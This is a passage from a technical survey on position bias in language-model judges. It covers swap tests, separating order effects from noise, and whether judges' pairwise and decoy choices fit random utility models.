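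Gemma's reversal rate corresponds to picking the first slot 88% of the time under the formula for a judge that ignores content, and Yi's corresponds to 63%. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below the ceiling, and Awuni and colleagues note that these rates alone cannot show whether the reversals come from noise or a mild position bias.

The panel's first-slot rate was 77.8%, so the first slot won both orderings of a pair about 56 percentage points more often than the second slot did. This gap is as large as the whole reversal rate, so almost all reversals, including those of Llama and Qwen, must have favoured the first slot. Noise would have divided them evenly between the slots. The judges declared ties in only about 3% of verdicts, too few to change this conclusion. Yi also cannot have ignored the content, because a judge that picked the first slot at random 63% of the time would choose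 the second slot in both orderings on about 14% of pairs.

A reversal rate below 50% does not show that a judge is free of order effects. If x wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the judge reverses on 41% of swaps. A judge with no order effect that picks x 71% of the time in either position would reverse at the same rate.

Repeating the question without a swap separates the order effect from random variation. If the tester repeats both orders equally often, the expected rate of disagreement between repeats is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Subtracting this from the reversal probability gives (a − b)², the square of the order effect. This is 0.12 for the judge with the order effect, whose repeats disagree 29% of the time, and zero for the other judge.

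This excess depends on the square of the order effect, so it is insensitive to small shifts. If order moves every choice probability by 10 percentage points, swaps produce only one more reversal in 100 than repeats do. With enough data, the order term can detect such a shift more easily.

### Results for recent judges

The subtraction by Lukassen and colleagues gives the following results for each language-model judge. They took 439 pairs of responses from public training datasets that mark one response in each pair as preferred. The user requests ranged from code to role play. The judges wrote a short explanation before giving their verdict.

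| Judge | Excess reversals per 100 pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 32 to 42 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 21 | 17 to 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 2 to 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 to 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | −1 to 3 |

The study reports position bias only when the whole interval lies above 5 in 100. None of the five judges from 2026 met this definition, though four showed a small effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero. The typed decision models all met it, with excesses of 8 to 24.

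Subtracting the rate of changed verdicts on repeated questions matters most for the less consistent judges. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 15% of its verdicts after an order swap, but also about 9% when given the same question again.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human preference labels. They measured how far each judge's rate of picking the first slot was from 50%, in either direction. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.7 for GPT-4o-mini and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. The largest gaps were 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. These two judges also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, with a reliability above 0.95. High repeatability therefore doesn't rule out order effects, since a judge that always picked the first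 slot would be perfectly repeatable.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini did much worse in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The judges compared two summaries of a text at temperature zero and replied with a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie. The table gives the published estimates converted to the order term γ defined above, where negative values indicate a bias towards the second slot. The last three columns count only pairs on which the swap changed the verdict.

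| Judge | Order term γ | Odds of the second slot on an even pair | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 110 to 1 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 3.1 to 1 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.22 | 1.2 to 1 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The estimate for DeepSeek is compatible with no order effect, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 the order term is larger than almost any difference in quality the model could represent. The odds exclude ties, which the judges could declare when two summaries seemed equal.

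Stronger models also show order effects when the task is hard enough. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge pairs of research proposals. Each of the 1,858 pairs contains an experiment design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one methodological flaw. A typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. The models could reason before answering, and most ran at high or maximum effort.

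Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound design in only one of the two orders on 871 pairs, a reversal rate of 47%. The rate was 23% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models tested, was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs and in 86% to 88% of single verdicts. A pair that a model gets right in only one order counts as half correct in the single-verdict score and as wrong in the both-orders score, so Claude Opus 5's reversal rate is twice the difference between its two scores, or roughly 16% to 20%.

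When a model was right in only one order, the sound design had usually come first, so the model had picked whichever design came first both times. Each model generally gave only one verdict per order, so the reversal rates include some noise, but noise would not favour one slot.

### Why the results differ

Lukassen and colleagues find almost no order effect in new judges, while Ebadian and colleagues find a large one in models that are only slightly older. The studies differ in their tasks, in how close the responses are and in how the judges reason.

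The task can change both the size and the direction of the effect. *Pair Difficulty Matters* reports swap tests with six small models on two sets of 200 texts. The judges had to choose the easier of two school reading passages from CLEAR, which teachers had compared for difficulty, and the better of two essays from ASAP, which had human grades. The next table gives the reversal rates for the quarter of pairs closest together in the human ratings and the quarter furthest apart, along with the share of all reversals in which the judge chose the first slot both times.

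| Judge | CLEAR: close / far pairs reversed | CLEAR: reversals to first slot | ASAP: close / far pairs reversed | ASAP: reversals to first slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% / 10% | 61% | 26% / 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% / 4% | 97% | 38% / 16% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% / 8% | 89% | 35% / 6% | 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% / 3% | 89% | 23% / 6% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% / 54% | 100% | 81% / 47% | 100% |
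| Gemma-3-12B | 43% / 4% | 99% | 22% / 5% | 86% |

When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after the order was swapped, it almost always favoured the first slot on the reading passages and the second slot on the essays. The favoured slot changed in the same way for both Ministral models. An order term estimated on one task is therefore a poor guide to the order effect on another, even for the same judge.

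The quality of the options may explain some of these switches. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, had three older models choose between résumés and between wall colours for a child's room. All three tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first one only in the best of four quality tiers.

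The closeness of a pair matters because the same shift in log-odds changes a choice probability most when that probability is near one half. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, every judge reversed its verdict more often on close pairs than on far ones.

The studies with high reversal rates used close pairs. Ebadian and colleagues changed only a few words in each proposal and removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders. That filter raises the reversal rate, so the 47% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 does not describe ordinary pairs. In the panel study by Awuni and colleagues, two human annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, which suggests that many pairs were hard to judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes an even more selective set of 29 pairs, in which the two responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and calls it a stress test.

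Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, used pairs in which a dataset had already marked one response as better, and did not select pairs for closeness in quality. But the pairs cannot explain the difference between GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in their study, because both models judged the same ones.

It is less clear whether reasoning reduces order effects. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a far larger order effect when judging summaries with a single-letter reply than Claude Haiku 5.5 had when judging chat responses and explaining its choice. But the two tests also differed in model version, task and tie option, so the explanation may not account for the gap. Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench result for Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a comparison within the same model, but the task still differs.

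The experiments by Jayarao and colleagues and by Buchanan and Foster, which switched reasoning on and off within one model, also support opposite conclusions.

Reasoning alone also does not eliminate order effects. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models designed to reason would have first-slot rates within 5 percentage points of one half, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were 8.3 and 9.4 points from one half. In Tampered ML, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned at maximum effort and still reversed its verdict on nearly half the pairs. More reasoning raised the share of pairs that each model got right in both orders, but that share also rises when a model corrects mistakes it had made in both orders.

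### Breaking ties or overriding a preference

If a judge finds two responses equally good, picking the first one does little harm. An order effect is more serious if it makes the judge pick a response it would otherwise consider worse. At temperature zero, swapping the order can reverse the verdict in either case, so a reversal doesn't show which one occurred.

Yin and colleagues separate them by asking the judge the same question in both orders, at temperatures 0 and 1. They sort the judge's preferences into three kinds.

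- A preference for a over b is robust if the judge picks a in both orders at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is fragile if the order decides the choice at temperature 0, but the judge picks a more than half the time at temperature 1, averaged over both orders.
- The judge is indifferent if the order decides at temperature 0 and each option wins half the time at temperature 1.

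In their example, option a is worth 5, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins, so the judge seems to have no preference. When random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the choices, which reveals a preference that the bonus had hidden.

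The colour experiment crossed three models with four quality tiers, for twelve combinations. At temperature 0, the models picked the same slot at least 98% of the time in all twelve. At temperature 1, eight combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, so in those eight the order had overridden a preference at temperature 0 rather than broken a tie.

However, the hidden preferences may have been weak. Yin and colleagues chose options of similar quality because order effects are strongest between them. In one of their clearest examples, a model's choices between two résumés split 60 to 40. Ignoring such a preference does little harm on any one pair, but the harm can add up if the same system is always in the favored slot.

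Results in *Pair Difficulty Matters* suggest that order can sometimes outweigh larger differences. Gemma-3-4B chose whichever text came first on about half of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart. The model may not have detected the difference that people saw, in which case order was still only deciding between texts it rated as equal. Its reversals did only limited harm to its overall ranking of the texts, which correlated with the human ranking at 0.68 on CLEAR, close to the 0.69 of the much more consistent GPT-5.4-nano.

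Tampered ML offers more direct evidence, because the models wrote down their reasons. Ebadian and colleagues took 8,781 cases in which a model chose the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the reasoning behind the correct choice. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. For Claude Opus 4.6, which reversed most often, the figure was 92%. The models were therefore usually not just guessing when they chose correctly.

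In some cases a model noticed the same feature in both orders but drew opposite conclusions from it. One model criticised a proposal for leaving failed cases out of a win rate when the sound design came first, and praised the same choice when the sound design came second. The audit covered only correct verdicts, so it does not show how often models excused a flaw in the other order and how often they missed it. Human reviewers judged that about 14% of the pairs had no clear flaw, so some reversals may come from pairs that were effectively ties.

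Order can affect a judge even when the verdict stays the same. On pairs that the models answered correctly in both orders, several models reported lower confidence and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models. A swap test that records only the winner would miss these effects.

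## Deciding whether an order effect breaks random utility

A judge that only compares pairs cannot break regularity, the rule that adding a response to a menu never raises the probability of choosing one already there. The only smaller menus inside {x, y} are {x} and {y}. The judge picks a lone response with probability 1, so adding a rival cannot raise that probability.

A swap test therefore cannot reveal a violation of regularity, however many verdicts change. Whether an order effect conflicts with random utility in some other way depends on how the tester treats order, so the same judge can fail under one treatment and pass under another. The tester can insist that a menu has no order, average the choice probabilities over orders, or treat the order as a separate part of the question.

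### The menu as an unordered set

A random utility model assigns a single probability, p(x, {x, y}), to choosing x over y. If a judge picks x 70% of the time when x appears first and 40% when it appears second, no distribution over rankings can produce both figures, and p(x, {x, y}) is not well defined.

On this strict reading, every order effect rules out random utility, even one of 0.1 percentage points. That conclusion adds little to the swap test, because it doesn't depend on how the judge's choices on different pairs are related.

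Economists have responded to order effects in people by changing the model. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) replaces the set of options with a list. It characterises choosers who pick either the first or the last of their top-ranked options, so order only breaks ties. A judge like this would show an order effect only between responses it considers equally good. But in the colour experiment by Yin and colleagues, order also overrode preferences.

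### Averaging over orders

The tester can instead show each pair in both orders and average the two win rates. For the judge above, the average is (0.70 + 0.40)/2 = 0.55. This is a choice probability, because it is how often x wins when a coin toss decides which response comes first. The tester then checks whether the averages for all the pairs fit a mixture of rankings.

The average describes the judge and the random choice of order together, so it suits a developer who randomises the order in practice. A developer who always lists one system's answers first gets 0.70 or 0.40, depending on which system it is, rather than the average of 0.55. Averaging also makes a judge with no preference look the same as a judge that always picks the first slot, since both produce 0.5 on every pair.

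### Order as a frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice. The order of two responses fits this definition. On this reading, the choice depends on the menu and the frame, and the tester checks whether one mixture of choosers can explain the choices in every frame.

Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, develop such a model for shops that highlight some of their products, for example with a "best-seller" banner. The menu stays fixed and only the highlighting changes. Each chooser gives option x a basic value u(x), plus a nonnegative bonus v(x) if x is highlighted, and picks the option with the highest total. The model is a fixed probability distribution over such choosers.

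This allows far more behaviour than ordinary random utility. With three options there are 6 rankings, but 33 types of chooser whose choices differ in at least one frame. Highlighting an option can make some choosers pick it when they would otherwise reject it, while leaving others unaffected.

The model still rules out some patterns of choice. Highlighting helps only the highlighted option, so removing the highlight from an option that a chooser did not pick cannot change that chooser's choice. Cheung and Masatlioglu show how this restricts a mixture of choosers, using options a, b and c. In their example, option a gets 70% of the choices when nothing is highlighted, 45% when either b or c is highlighted, and 10% when both are. No mixture of these choosers can produce this decline, even though it looks natural.

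1. Highlighting b alone lowers a's share from 70% to 45%, so choosers with a total weight of 25% leave a for b.
2. Highlighting c alone has the same effect, so choosers with a weight of 25% leave a for c.
3. Anyone who leaves a when both rivals are highlighted leaves for one of them, and would also have left if that rival alone had been highlighted.
4. At most 50% can therefore leave, and a must keep at least 20%.

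A tester can adapt the model to a judge by treating one slot as the highlight. On a single pair, each draw from the mixture produces one of three behaviours: x wins in both orders, y wins in both orders, or the favoured slot wins in both. The judge that picks x 70% of the time in the first slot and 40% in the second fits the model, with weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on these behaviours. A single pair contradicts the model only if a response wins less often in the favoured slot than in the other.

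This restriction matters more across many pairs. Yin and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to pick the first of two good options but the second of two poor ones. A single favoured slot cannot explain this pattern if each option keeps its own bonus and no bonus is negative. Allowing negative bonuses would explain it, but the bonus model would then rule out fewer results.

*A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists* (Ishii, Kovach and Ulku, 2020) offers another account, in which the chooser reads down the list to a random depth and chooses among the options read. Suppose a judge stops after the first response with probability d, and otherwise reads both and picks x with probability p. Then x wins with probability d + (1 − d)p in the first slot and (1 − d)p in the second. The order effect equals d on every pair and always favours the first slot. The model therefore cannot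 describe Claude Haiku 4.5's choices in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where it strongly favoured the second summary.

### The triangle inequality and mixtures of rankings

Once the tester has one probability for each pair, they can check the triangle inequality. Under random utility, p(x over y) + p(y over z) + p(z over x) cannot exceed 2 for any three responses x, y and z. The same limit applies to the reverse cycle, so the sum also cannot fall below 1.

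If all three probabilities are 0.6, the sum is 1.8 and the judge passes, even though its majority verdicts form a cycle. One mixture that produces these probabilities divides a weight of 0.6 equally among the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over all six rankings. If all three probabilities are 0.8, the sum is 2.4 and no mixture of rankings can produce them.

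A judge can also violate random utility when its majority preferences contain no cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example in which x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time, and x beats z only 60% of the time. The majority preferences match the ranking x, y, z. Under random utility, rankings with y above x have a total probability of 0.1, as do rankings with z above y. All other rankings put x above z, so x should beat z at least 80% of the time. Equivalently, the probabilities that x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which exceeds the random utility limit of 2.

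With three responses, these limits can be pictured in a cube, where the judge's three probabilities are the coordinates of a point. Six of the cube's eight corners correspond to rankings, and the other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are perfect cycles. Mixtures of rankings are weighted averages of the six ranking corners, and together they form a flat-faced solid called a polytope. The triangle inequality cuts off the two cyclic corners, which removes a third of the cube's volume.

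With up to five responses, checking the triangle inequalities for every set of three is enough to tell whether a judge's choices fit a mixture of rankings. With more than five, a judge can satisfy every triangle inequality without fitting any such mixture. Si gives an example with seven responses, numbered 1 to 7. In one version, the judge picks the lower number 51% of the time when the two numbers differ by 1 or 2, and 99% of the time when they differ by 3 or more.

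To see why this fails, we say that a ranking has an upset in a pair when it puts the higher-numbered response on top. Response 1 almost always ranks above response 5, so a ranking that puts 3 above 1 almost always puts 3 above 5 too. Response 3 beats 1 about half the time and 5 about half the time, so these two events nearly coincide. Almost every ranking therefore has an upset in exactly one of the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 5). The same argument applies to every two neighbouring pairs in the loop (1, 3), (3, 4), (4, 6), (2, 4), (4, 5), (5, 7), (3, 5) and back to (1, 3). Upsets would have to alternate around this loop of seven pairs, which is impossible because seven is odd.

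Larger sets of responses therefore need further inequalities. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that a manageable complete list exists for every number of options: a closely related problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. For moderate numbers of responses, the tester can skip the inequalities and use a linear program, a standard method for finding values that satisfy a set of linear conditions, to search for weights on the rankings that reproduce every pairwise probability. Seven responses have 5,040 rankings and 21 pairs.

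### Three identical responses

Suppose responses x, y and z are identical, and a judge picks whichever response comes first 90% of the time. The judge has no preference among the responses, but its test result depends on how the tester orders the responses in each pair.

| Pairs as shown, first slot first | p(x over y) | p(y over z) | p(z over x) | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y), (y, z), (z, x) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Fails |
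| (x, y), (y, z), (x, z) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Passes |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Passes |

In the top row, each response comes first once, so the judge's preference for the first slot looks like a strong cycle. Any judge that picks the first slot more than two thirds of the time on equal responses would violate random utility in this layout. In the middle row, x always comes first and z always comes second. The data fit a mixture with 90% of its weight on the ranking x, y, z and 10% on z, y, x, so the judge appears to have a clear ranking of three identical responses.

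Holding the order fixed, then, does not remove a slot preference from the data. This matters for *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, in which the researchers conclude that order effects cannot explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity they found. They had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The violations remained significant for every model and task when the researchers analysed each prompt wording and order separately.

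A Bradley–Terry judge with a slot preference can violate strong stochastic transitivity even when the order of presentation is fixed. Suppose x has a score of 0, y and z each have a score of 1, the first slot adds 2, and the tester always shows the earlier letter first. Then x beats y 73% of the time, y beats z 88% of the time, and x beats z 73% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 88%. The triangle inequality still holds, because the probabilities that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x add up to 1.88, which is below the limit of 2.

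The study's other main result favours random utility in the wider sense. A mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single one in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. Each Bradley–Terry model is a mixture of rankings, so the combined model is also a mixture of rankings. But the mixture could predict better than a single model and still not fit the data completely.

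### Moral choices by five models

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues tested whether language models' choices fit a mixture of rankings, both for each presentation order separately and after averaging over the orders. The models chose the morally worse of two short scenes rather than grading responses. For example, one scene has a woman throwing her cat across the room for scratching the furniture, and another has a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon.

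Each scene violates one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers used six blocks of scenes, from more to less severe, and showed every pair in both orders. Five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 choice sets, each containing 21 probabilities.

The models answered with a single digit, without reasoning. The researchers read the probabilities from the first token, so there was no sampling error. They then used a linear program to look for a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce those probabilities. They also checked whether the majority verdicts in each set followed a single ranking.

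| Model | Sets with one majority ranking, of 12 | Sets consistent with random utility, of 12 | Average consistent with random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 0 | No |

Only 13 of the 60 sets (22%) were consistent with random utility. This percentage doesn't show how far the models were from consistency, because a confident model can fail through a small deviation. In one of GPT-5.2's sets, a single ranking predicted every choice with a probability of at least 0.9, yet no mixture of rankings fitted the choices. The same would happen if a model chose x over y with probability 0.999, y over z with 0.999 and x over z with 0.95. It would then choose z over x with probability 0.05, and the sum around the cycle would be 0.999 + 0.999 + 0.05 = 2.048, which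 exceeds random utility's limit of 2.

Reversing the order of the scenes in each pair changed the majority ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In 5 of the 30, it changed whether the set was consistent with random utility.

Gemini's fifth block is an extreme case. In the original order, Gemini ranked violations from worst to least bad as physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty. With the pairs reversed, the ranking became loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care. The majority verdict changed on 20 of the 21 pairs, so on each of those pairs the same slot won in both orders. The slot-picking judge above would also reverse its ranking if the tester swapped the order of every pair in the middle row of its table.

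Wasson and colleagues then averaged the 12 probabilities that each model gave for each pair of principles. Four of the five models passed, including Gemini, which had failed in all 12 separate sets. All four ranked physical care as the most serious violation and loyalty as the least. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not appear in any of the separate sets. Llama 4 failed even after averaging, with majority cycles in 11 of the 35 possible groups of three principles.

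The models may lack settled preferences about many of these scenes, so a judge comparing a correct answer with a wrong one could be much more stable. The 22% figure is therefore not an estimate for AI judges. But the effect of averaging applies to any task, because it follows from the mathematics.

### Why averaging can hide violations

The polytope of ranking mixtures is convex, so the average of any points in it is also in it. If a judge passes the random utility test in both orders, it also passes when its choice probabilities are averaged across the two orders. The same holds for answers pooled across prompts.

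The average of two orders can satisfy random utility even when neither order does, because two points outside a convex set can have a midpoint inside it. In the top row of the table for identical responses, the probabilities are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which sum to 2.7. Reversing all three pairs changes them to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which sum to 0.3. Both points lie outside the polytope, on opposite sides, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is at its centre.

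The averages in the moral study combine six blocks of different scenes as well as two orders, so we can't tell from them how many models would have passed after averaging over order alone. A model may reasonably rank the principles differently when the scenes change.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, averaged over the two orders only. They extended their earlier study of gambles to 20 open-weight models, giving each model 30 tests made up of five sets of five gambles in six formats. After averaging over order, the models passed the test for mixtures of rankings a mean of 25.2 times out of 30 at temperature 0.2 and 28.1 times at temperature 2.0. They attribute the rise to choice probabilities moving towards one half, a value that always passes the test, rather than to more coherent preferences.

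They also applied stricter forms of transitivity, which require choice probabilities of at least 0.75 or 0.9. Models met these conditions much more often before averaging, and almost none met them afterward. A slot preference can produce this pattern. In the example above, probabilities of 0.9 seem to reveal a firm ranking but become 0.5 once the tester averages over both orders.

The order of the questions can also matter if the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. When Song and colleagues added the ten previous choices to the prompt, the average number of tests passed by 12 models fell from 26.4 to 16.7. For Llama 2 13B Base, the number ranged from 0 to 30 depending on the order of the questions. Asking each question in a fresh call avoids this problem.

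Failing after averaging is stronger evidence than passing. By convexity, a judge that fails after averaging must also fail in at least one of the two orders. With up to five responses, failing after averaging also rules out the frame model with one favoured slot. To show this, we score each draw from that model, giving x one point against y if x wins in both orders, half a point if the slot decides, and none if x loses in both. Averaged over draws, these points equal the order-averaged choice probabilities.

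The points for x against y, y against z and z against x cannot add up to more than 2. If x beats y and y beats z from the worse slot, then x also beats z from the worse slot, so z gets no points against x. If only one of the three comparisons is won from the worse slot, the other two contribute at most half a point each. The averages therefore satisfy every triangle inequality. For up to five responses, averages are consistent with random utility exactly when they satisfy these inequalities.

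One model in the gamble study, Gemma 3 27B, failed in this way, passing only about 5 or 6 of its 30 tests at every temperature with results averaged over both orders. Each set contained five gambles, so a preference for one slot, however strong, cannot explain those failures.

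## Adding a third response: decoys and tests of regularity

A test of regularity needs at least three responses. The judge chooses between x and y many times, then chooses repeatedly among x, y and a third response, z. If x or y gets a larger share of the choices when z is included, the judge has violated regularity.

### The basic test

In the bread example, x is the brief answer and y is the thorough one. The decoy, z, is a copy of y with an important step missing, and it is meant to make y look better. The test takes four steps.

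1. Check the decoy on pairs. The judge should pick y over z nearly every time, but should divide its choices between x and z.
2. Ask for a choice from {x, y} n times in fresh calls, with x first in half of them.
3. Ask for a choice from {x, y, z} n times with the same instructions. Put x ahead of y in half of the calls, and keep z in the same slot throughout.
4. Subtract y's share on the pair from its share on the larger menu, and divide the difference by its standard error.

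Suppose the judge picks y in 45% of 1,600 answers on the pair. With z on the menu, the judge picks x in 49% of 1,600 more answers, y in 50% and z in 1%. Y's share rises by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points, so the rise is 2.8 standard errors. If regularity held, a rise this large would occur by chance less than 0.3% of the time.

The tester should name y as the target in advance. When the judge almost never picks z, random error will usually push either x or y above its original share, so picking the target after seeing the results would double the false-positive rate. Passing the test also covers only these two menus, whereas *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) tests language models on 8,807 menus together.

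### Similarity, attraction and compromise

A third response can change the choice between the other two in several ways, and not all of them break regularity.

| Effect | Third response | Prediction | Does it break regularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | About as good as y and much like it | y loses proportionally more than x | Not necessarily |
| Attraction | Clearly worse than y, but not than x | y's share rises | Yes |
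| Repulsion | Clearly worse than y, but not than x | x's share rises | Yes |
| Compromise | More extreme than y, so that y becomes the middle option | The odds of y against x rise | Only if y's own share rises |

The near-copy y′ described earlier shows a pure similarity effect. It took half of y's share and left x's unchanged, so the odds of choosing x over y rose.

A compromise effect could arise if the tester added a ten-page treatise on bread to the brief answer x and the thorough answer y, making y the middle option. If the judge then picks x 45% of the time, y 44% and the treatise 11%, the odds of y against x have risen from 0.82 to 0.98. But y's share has fallen from 45% to 44%, so regularity holds.

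Similarity and repulsion both move the odds towards x, but they can be distinguished by how often the judge picks z. In similarity, z takes choices from y. If the judge hardly ever picks z and y still loses 5 points, most of those choices must have gone to x, as in repulsion.

A judge that shows one of these effects may not show the others. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes a choice rule that can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. Under another rule in the same paper, attraction requires a change in which attributes the chooser considers relevant. A judge might work this way if a copy of y with a missing step draws its attention to completeness, which favours y over the brief answer.

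### When a change in the odds breaks regularity

Many experiments report only whether the odds between x and y changed, which is a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Whether the same change also breaks regularity depends on how often the judge picks z. The shares on each menu add up to 1, so

change in x's share = share lost by y − share taken by z.

x's share rises whenever y loses more than z takes. If the judge never picks z, any real change in the odds raises one of the two original shares and breaks regularity.

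When z does take some share, there is a threshold. Let p be x's share on the pair, c the share of z on the larger menu, and k the factor by which adding z multiplies the odds of x against y, with k above 1. Then x's new share is (1 − c) · kp / (kp + 1 − p). This exceeds p exactly when

c < (1 − p)(1 − 1/k).

If the odds move towards y instead, the same formula applies with x and y swapped. The table gives the threshold for some typical values.

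| Original share of the response that gains in the odds | Odds × 1.1 | Odds × 1.5 | Odds × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.5% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 1.8% | 6.7% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

In the decoy example, y starts at 45% and its odds against x rise by a factor of 1.25, so its share rises as long as the decoy takes less than 11%. The decoy took 1%, so y's share rose. In the paraphrase test by Rajput and colleagues, the third option exceeded the threshold. The paraphrase took slightly more than the original wrong label lost, so the correct label's share fell even though its odds against that label improved.

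A response can also win every pair and then lose on the full menu. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) studied two models that give every option on a list a probability in a single pass. In 22% to 38% of the errors on longer lists, the correct option had beaten each of its rivals in a two-option question. This cannot happen under IIA, because the strongest option in pairs must also be the strongest on every menu.

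Random utility allows an option to win every pairwise comparison and still be the least chosen from the full menu. Suppose a judge draws the ranking y, x, z with probability 0.40, z, x, y with 0.35, and x, y, z with 0.25. It picks x over y 60% of the time and x over z 65% of the time, but picks x from all three only 25% of the time, because it ranks x second in the other 75% of draws.

### How a slot preference can imitate a decoy

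An order effect can raise a response's share even when the third response is not a decoy. Suppose a judge values x at 5, y at 0 and z at −100, adds 10 to whichever response comes first, and picks the highest total.

| Order shown | Totals, in the order shown | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 15, 0 | x |
| y, x | 10, 5 | y |
| x, y, z | 15, 0, −100 | x |
| x, z, y | 15, −100, 0 | x |
| y, x, z | 10, 5, −100 | y |
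| y, z, x | 10, −100, 5 | y |
| z, x, y | −90, 5, 0 | x |
| z, y, x | −90, 0, 5 | x |

Averaged over orders, x wins 1/2 of the pairs and 2/3 of the triples. Adding z raises x's share by 17 percentage points, even though z is far worse than both of the others and resembles neither. When z comes first, it gets the bonus but still loses, and the judge picks x because it is the best response.

The averaged shares violate regularity, so no mixture of rankings fits them. But z did not change how the judge values x and y, since those values are the same in every row of the table.

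Keeping z last solves the problem for this judge. Across the orders x, y, z and y, x, z, the judge picks x once and y once, as it does when shown only the pair, so x's share returns to 1/2.

Always putting z last makes things worse, however, for a judge that favours the last slot. If the last response gets the bonus of 10, x and y still each win half of the pairs. But z gets the bonus in every triple, so x wins them all and its share rises from 1/2 to 1. The tester should put z first for such a judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 might need that layout, because it strongly favoured the second of two summaries in the swap tests above.

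A tester who doesn't know which slot the judge favours can run both layouts and require a rise in each, but this still fails if the judge favours both ends of the list over the middle. Comparing two decoys works for any slot preference.

Let z₁ be a worse copy of y, and z₂ a worse copy of x. The judge chooses from {x, y, z₁} and from {x, y, z₂}, and the tester adds y's share on the first menu to x's share on the second. Regularity says that neither can exceed the share on the pair, and the two shares on the pair add up to 1. Therefore

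p(y, {x, y, z₁}) + p(x, {x, y, z₂}) ≤ 1.

A sum above 1 breaks regularity, so the tester can detect a violation without asking about the pair. Slot bonuses cannot produce such a sum if z₂ appears in the same slots as z₁. For any one layout and set of values and bonuses, y wins the first menu only if it beats x from those slots, and x wins the second only if it beats y from the same slots. Both cannot happen, so the two shares, averaged over all layouts, values and bonuses, add up to at most 1. The judge in the table gives 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 and passes.

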